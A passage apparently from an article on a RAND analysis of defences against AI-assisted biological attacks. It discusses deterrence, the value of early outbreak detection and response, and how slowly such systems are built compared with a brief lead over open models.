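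RAND expects different measures to work against different attackers. A lone person with little money or training may fail if information and materials are hard to get. Guerra says model safeguards alone won't slow a sophisticated state programme, but the prospect of early detection and blame might. That argument seems right for a government that fears retaliation, but less convincing for someone who expects to die in the attack or wants credit for it.

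A fast response reduces the harm even when deterrence fails. If infections doubled every five days, finding an outbreak 15 days earlier would mean an eighth as many people were infected when the response began. The same detection and response systems would help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, so they are worth paying for even if no one attempts an AI-assisted attack.

But they are slow to build. RAND warns that some of its measures will take years to develop and test, and that several lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A four-month lead over open models is far too short to set up a system for detecting outbreaks, though it might be long enough to finish one that was nearly ready.
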